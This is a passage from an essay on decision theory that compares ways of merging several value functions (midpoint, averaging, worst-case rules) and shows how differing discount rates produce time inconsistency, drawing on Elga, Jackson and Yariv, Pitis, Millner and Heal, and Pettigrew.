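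With values, the midpoint of the range of weights depends on the units. If she measures knowledge in units half as large, her range becomes about 0.05 to 0.67, and its midpoint is 0.36, which corresponds to about 0.53 in the old units. A project that scored (−10, 10) in the old units is worth −1 at the original midpoint of 0.45 but about 0.6 at 0.53, so her choice of unit determines whether it goes ahead.

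A trustee has another reason to hesitate. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study a planner acting for people who each have a set of utility functions. They propose that if nobody regards one option as at least as good as another, the planner shouldn't either. Together with the usual requirement to respect unanimous preferences, this implies that if everyone has the same set, the planner must use that set. Suppose every resident has the woman's value set. None of them regards the hospital as at least as good as the observatory, but at a weight of 0.45 the trust ranks the hospital higher, by 5.5 to 4.5. The trustee can fairly reply that the money has to go somewhere, but this doesn't justify treating the hospital as better in every later decision.

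Elga originally wrote that the midpoint rule makes people bet just as if they had precise probabilities. He withdrew this claim in his errata because Sarah Moss had described an agent who follows the rule but bets in a way that no rational agent with precise probabilities would. He concluded that the rule had even more serious problems than he had thought.

A case with three goods shows how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose the woman's value set includes every possible weighting of illness, knowledge and beauty, and she judges each act by the midpoint between its highest and lowest scores. She considers three acts, each of which scores 10 on a different good and −9 on the other two. The midpoint is 0.5 every time, so if she judges the acts one by one, she does all three and ends up at (−8, −8, −8). No single function would lead her to do this. To merge her functions properly, she has to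 fix one set of weights and use it for everything. (With only two goods, the midpoint of an act's scores is the same as its score at the midpoint weight, so the problem doesn't arise for the two buildings.)

### When the functions discount the future differently

Fixed weights can still produce an inconsistency if the value functions discount later benefits at different rates. Suppose one function multiplies a benefit by 0.9 for each period of delay and the other multiplies it by 0.5. The woman averages the two functions with equal weights.

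| Benefit | Function with 0.9 | Function with 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 next period | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 in period five | 5.90 | 0.31 | 3.11 |
| 13 in period six | 6.91 | 0.20 | 3.56 |

The average ranks 10 now above 13 next period, but it ranks 13 in period six above 10 in period five. An agent who follows the average will therefore change her mind when period five arrives, because she will then face the first choice again. Neither function alone produces a reversal, since the patient one always ranks waiting higher and the impatient one never does. An agent who acts only on shared verdicts has no verdict to reverse, because the functions disagree at both dates.

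The reversal happens because a benefit due in period five is today worth 59% of its full value under the patient function but only 3% under the impatient one. The patient function therefore determines nearly all choices about distant benefits. When period five arrives, the benefit has its full value under both functions.

This can lead a merged agent to a dominated result. Suppose she is due to receive 10 in period five. She pays a small fee now to receive 13 in period six instead, then pays another in period five to switch back. Both functions rank this outcome below keeping what she had. If she foresees the second switch, she will decline the first, but she would then be willing to pay for a contract that prevented her from switching back.

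Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups whose members discount the future at different rates, and point out that the members could also be competing motives within one person. They prove that if the members value each period's benefits alike, any weighted sum of their value functions that gives weight to at least two different discount rates will favour the present in this way.

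Their main theorem also covers other ways of merging. Suppose a single collective function never goes against a unanimous preference, ranks two streams of benefits the same way regardless of when they start, and ignores any periods in which the streams are identical. If the members all have different discount rates, this function must follow one member's preferences. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), therefore calls every efficient, non-dictatorial method of merging time-inconsistent.

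Averaging the discount factors instead of the scores avoids the reversals but goes against shared verdicts. Suppose the woman uses a factor of 0.7 and considers a project that gains 48 now, loses 140 next period and gains 100 the period after. The project is worth

48 − 126 + 81 = 3 at 0.9,

48 − 70 + 25 = 3 at 0.5, and

48 − 98 + 49 = −1 at 0.7.

She would turn down a project that both her original functions favour. Jackson and Yariv give a similar example with factors of 0, 1 and 1/2.

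She could avoid both problems by picking one of the original functions, but that is the arbitrary choice she wanted to avoid. Few people seem to choose consistently for others. In laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv asked subjects to choose for people with different assigned discount factors. Three quarters favoured the present and fewer than 2% were time consistent. But if all the functions discount at the same rate, she can average them without these problems.

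In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) finds a similar problem in designing artificial agents with several objectives. In his example, an agent chooses each period between work, which is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Adding the two objectives gives 3.00 for working forever, 1.00 for playing forever, and 3.20 for playing once and then working forever. The agent therefore plays in the first period and plans to work from the next one on. It makes the same calculation every period, so it never starts working.

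Pitis calls this behaviour "plainly irrational". Playing forever scores very badly on the merged function, but no plan dominates it, because the function for play ranks it first. The standard by which the agent fails comes from merging, since neither objective had it on its own.

His theorem assumes that the objectives and their combination each satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. It also assumes that the combination ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. Under these conditions, an agent can't combine objectives with different discount factors unless its rewards depend on its history.

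He solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every period. After one period of play, work has a weight of 0.9 and play has a weight of 0.5. Starting work is then worth 2.70, while playing for one more period first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work.

Millner and Heal (2016) reach the same rule in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replying to Jackson and Yariv. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes a separate assumption, that the merged preferences are the same at every date. Without this assumption, a merged function can be consistent if its weights shift in this way. The woman would then keep to her decision to wait for the 13.

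To do this, she has to remember when she started, so merging no longer saves her from keeping track of the past. The impatient function also loses nearly all its influence. If the two functions start with equal weights, its share of the total weight is below 0.3% after ten periods.

Whether this is fair depends on why the functions differ. Millner and Heal imagine twins, one impatient and one patient, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent much more of hers. A planner who weighted the twins equally again would want to take money from the patient twin, although each has had the share she was due. Here it seems right to keep to the original division. Millner and Heal think fresh weights may better describe decisions that pass from one generation to the next.

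Pitis also doubts that the first generation should decide everything. He suggests mixing the shifted weights with a new set each period. In an example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, one such mixture gives the first decision-maker a value of 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 and still lets later preferences take over.

### Choosing by the lowest score

The worst-case rule keeps all the functions and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score is −5 for Act A alone, −7.5 for Act B alone, 5 for both acts and 0 for neither.

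If the woman has done Act A, doing Act B raises the lowest score from −5 to 5, so she does it. If she has refused Act A, doing Act B would lower the lowest score from 0 to −7.5, so she refuses. When she considers Act A, she can therefore predict a lowest score of 5 if she does it and 0 if she refuses, so she does both acts.

This is why Elga removed the rule from his list of permissive rules. He credited a long correspondence with Seidenfeld and an independent explanation by Sahlin and Weirich, who defend the rule against his argument in *Unsharp sharpness*.

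The rule also respects separability. The woman treats Act B differently after doing Act A because Act B's results are then different, and she needs no plan to hold her to that choice. Without chance events, an agent with foresight who follows the rule never ends up with a dominated result, because any result that scores higher on every function also has a higher lowest score, so she would have chosen it instead.

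She does have to score complete results instead of judging each act separately. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives an example with two choices. In the first, an agent can have 1 for sure, or 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The second is the same, except that the gamble gives 3 if it stays dry. An agent who looks only at the worst case of each option takes the sure thing twice and gets 2, although the two gambles together guarantee 3. The woman would make the same mistake if she judged Act A and Act B separately, since the lowest score of each is negative.

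Elga's complaint about precision applies less to the worst-case rule than to the midpoint rule. Someone whose probability for H runs from 10% to 80% will pay up to $10 for the $100 ticket, but won't supply one for less than $80. Between those prices she does neither, so there is no single price at which she would both buy a ticket and supply one.

However, the rule is pessimistic in a way that none of her idealizations recommends. Between the hospital at (10, 0), the observatory at (0, 10) and the school at (4, 4), it picks the school, which none of her functions ranks first. In the coin example from Troffaes, it likewise picks the sure payment. Troffaes thinks the rule suits someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice under this kind of uncertainty may violate the usual consistency conditions,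 and that aversion to ambiguity is only a "semi-rational" response that emerges when consistency is forced on the agent.

Chance events cause a more serious problem. Elga notes in his errata that Seidenfeld showed the rule sometimes requires an agent to give up value to avoid relevant information. Suppose a fair coin has decided whether the bequest funds the hospital or the observatory, and the woman may still switch to the school. If she hasn't seen the coin, she keeps the gamble, which is worth (5, 5). If she sees that it chose the hospital, she compares a lowest score of 2 with the school's 4 and switches. She also switches if it chose the observatory, whose lowest score is 1. Looking at the coin therefore takes her from (5, 5) to (4, 4), and she would give up almost a point on every function to avoid looking. If she can't avoid it, she follows a dominated policy, even though she foresaw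 everything. A merged function with a weight of 0.45 would keep whichever project the coin chose.

The worst-case rule also requires a common scale. Averaging requires only a common unit, but comparing lowest scores also requires a common zero. Suppose the woman has only the functions with weights of 0.1 and 0.8, and adds 20 to every score from the second. This changes no shared verdict and doesn't affect which option has the highest average. But Act A alone now scores 12.5 and 15, while doing both acts scores 5 and 25, so the worst-case rule selects Act A alone. When the bets are in dollars, the functions already share a unit and a zero.

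She could set the zero on every function at her starting position, but she would then have to keep it there. If she reset it after Act A, Act B would have a lowest score of −7.5 and she would refuse it. Foreseeing this, she would refuse Act A too, and so would again refuse both acts.

Differences in discounting also affect the worst-case rule. Suppose the functions again have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent can choose either a gain of 4 now or a gain of 20 now followed by a loss of 19 next period. The second option scores 2.9 on the patient function and 10.5 on the impatient one, so the rule picks the first. If both options start one period later, their lowest scores are 2 and 2.61, so the rule picks the second. An agent who decides a period ahead will therefore change her mind when the time comes.

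Pettigrew doubts that such cases can settle which rule is best, because a rule that does badly in a few situations might do well enough elsewhere to make up for it. He proposes applying each rule to the choice of which rule the agent should use. Expected utility theory with precise probabilities recommends itself, while nearly all the rules he examines for sets of probabilities don't. If the result carries over to values, it favours a single value function. But it doesn't determine which one the woman should have, since a function with a weight of 0.1 would recommend itself, and so would one with a weight of 0.8.
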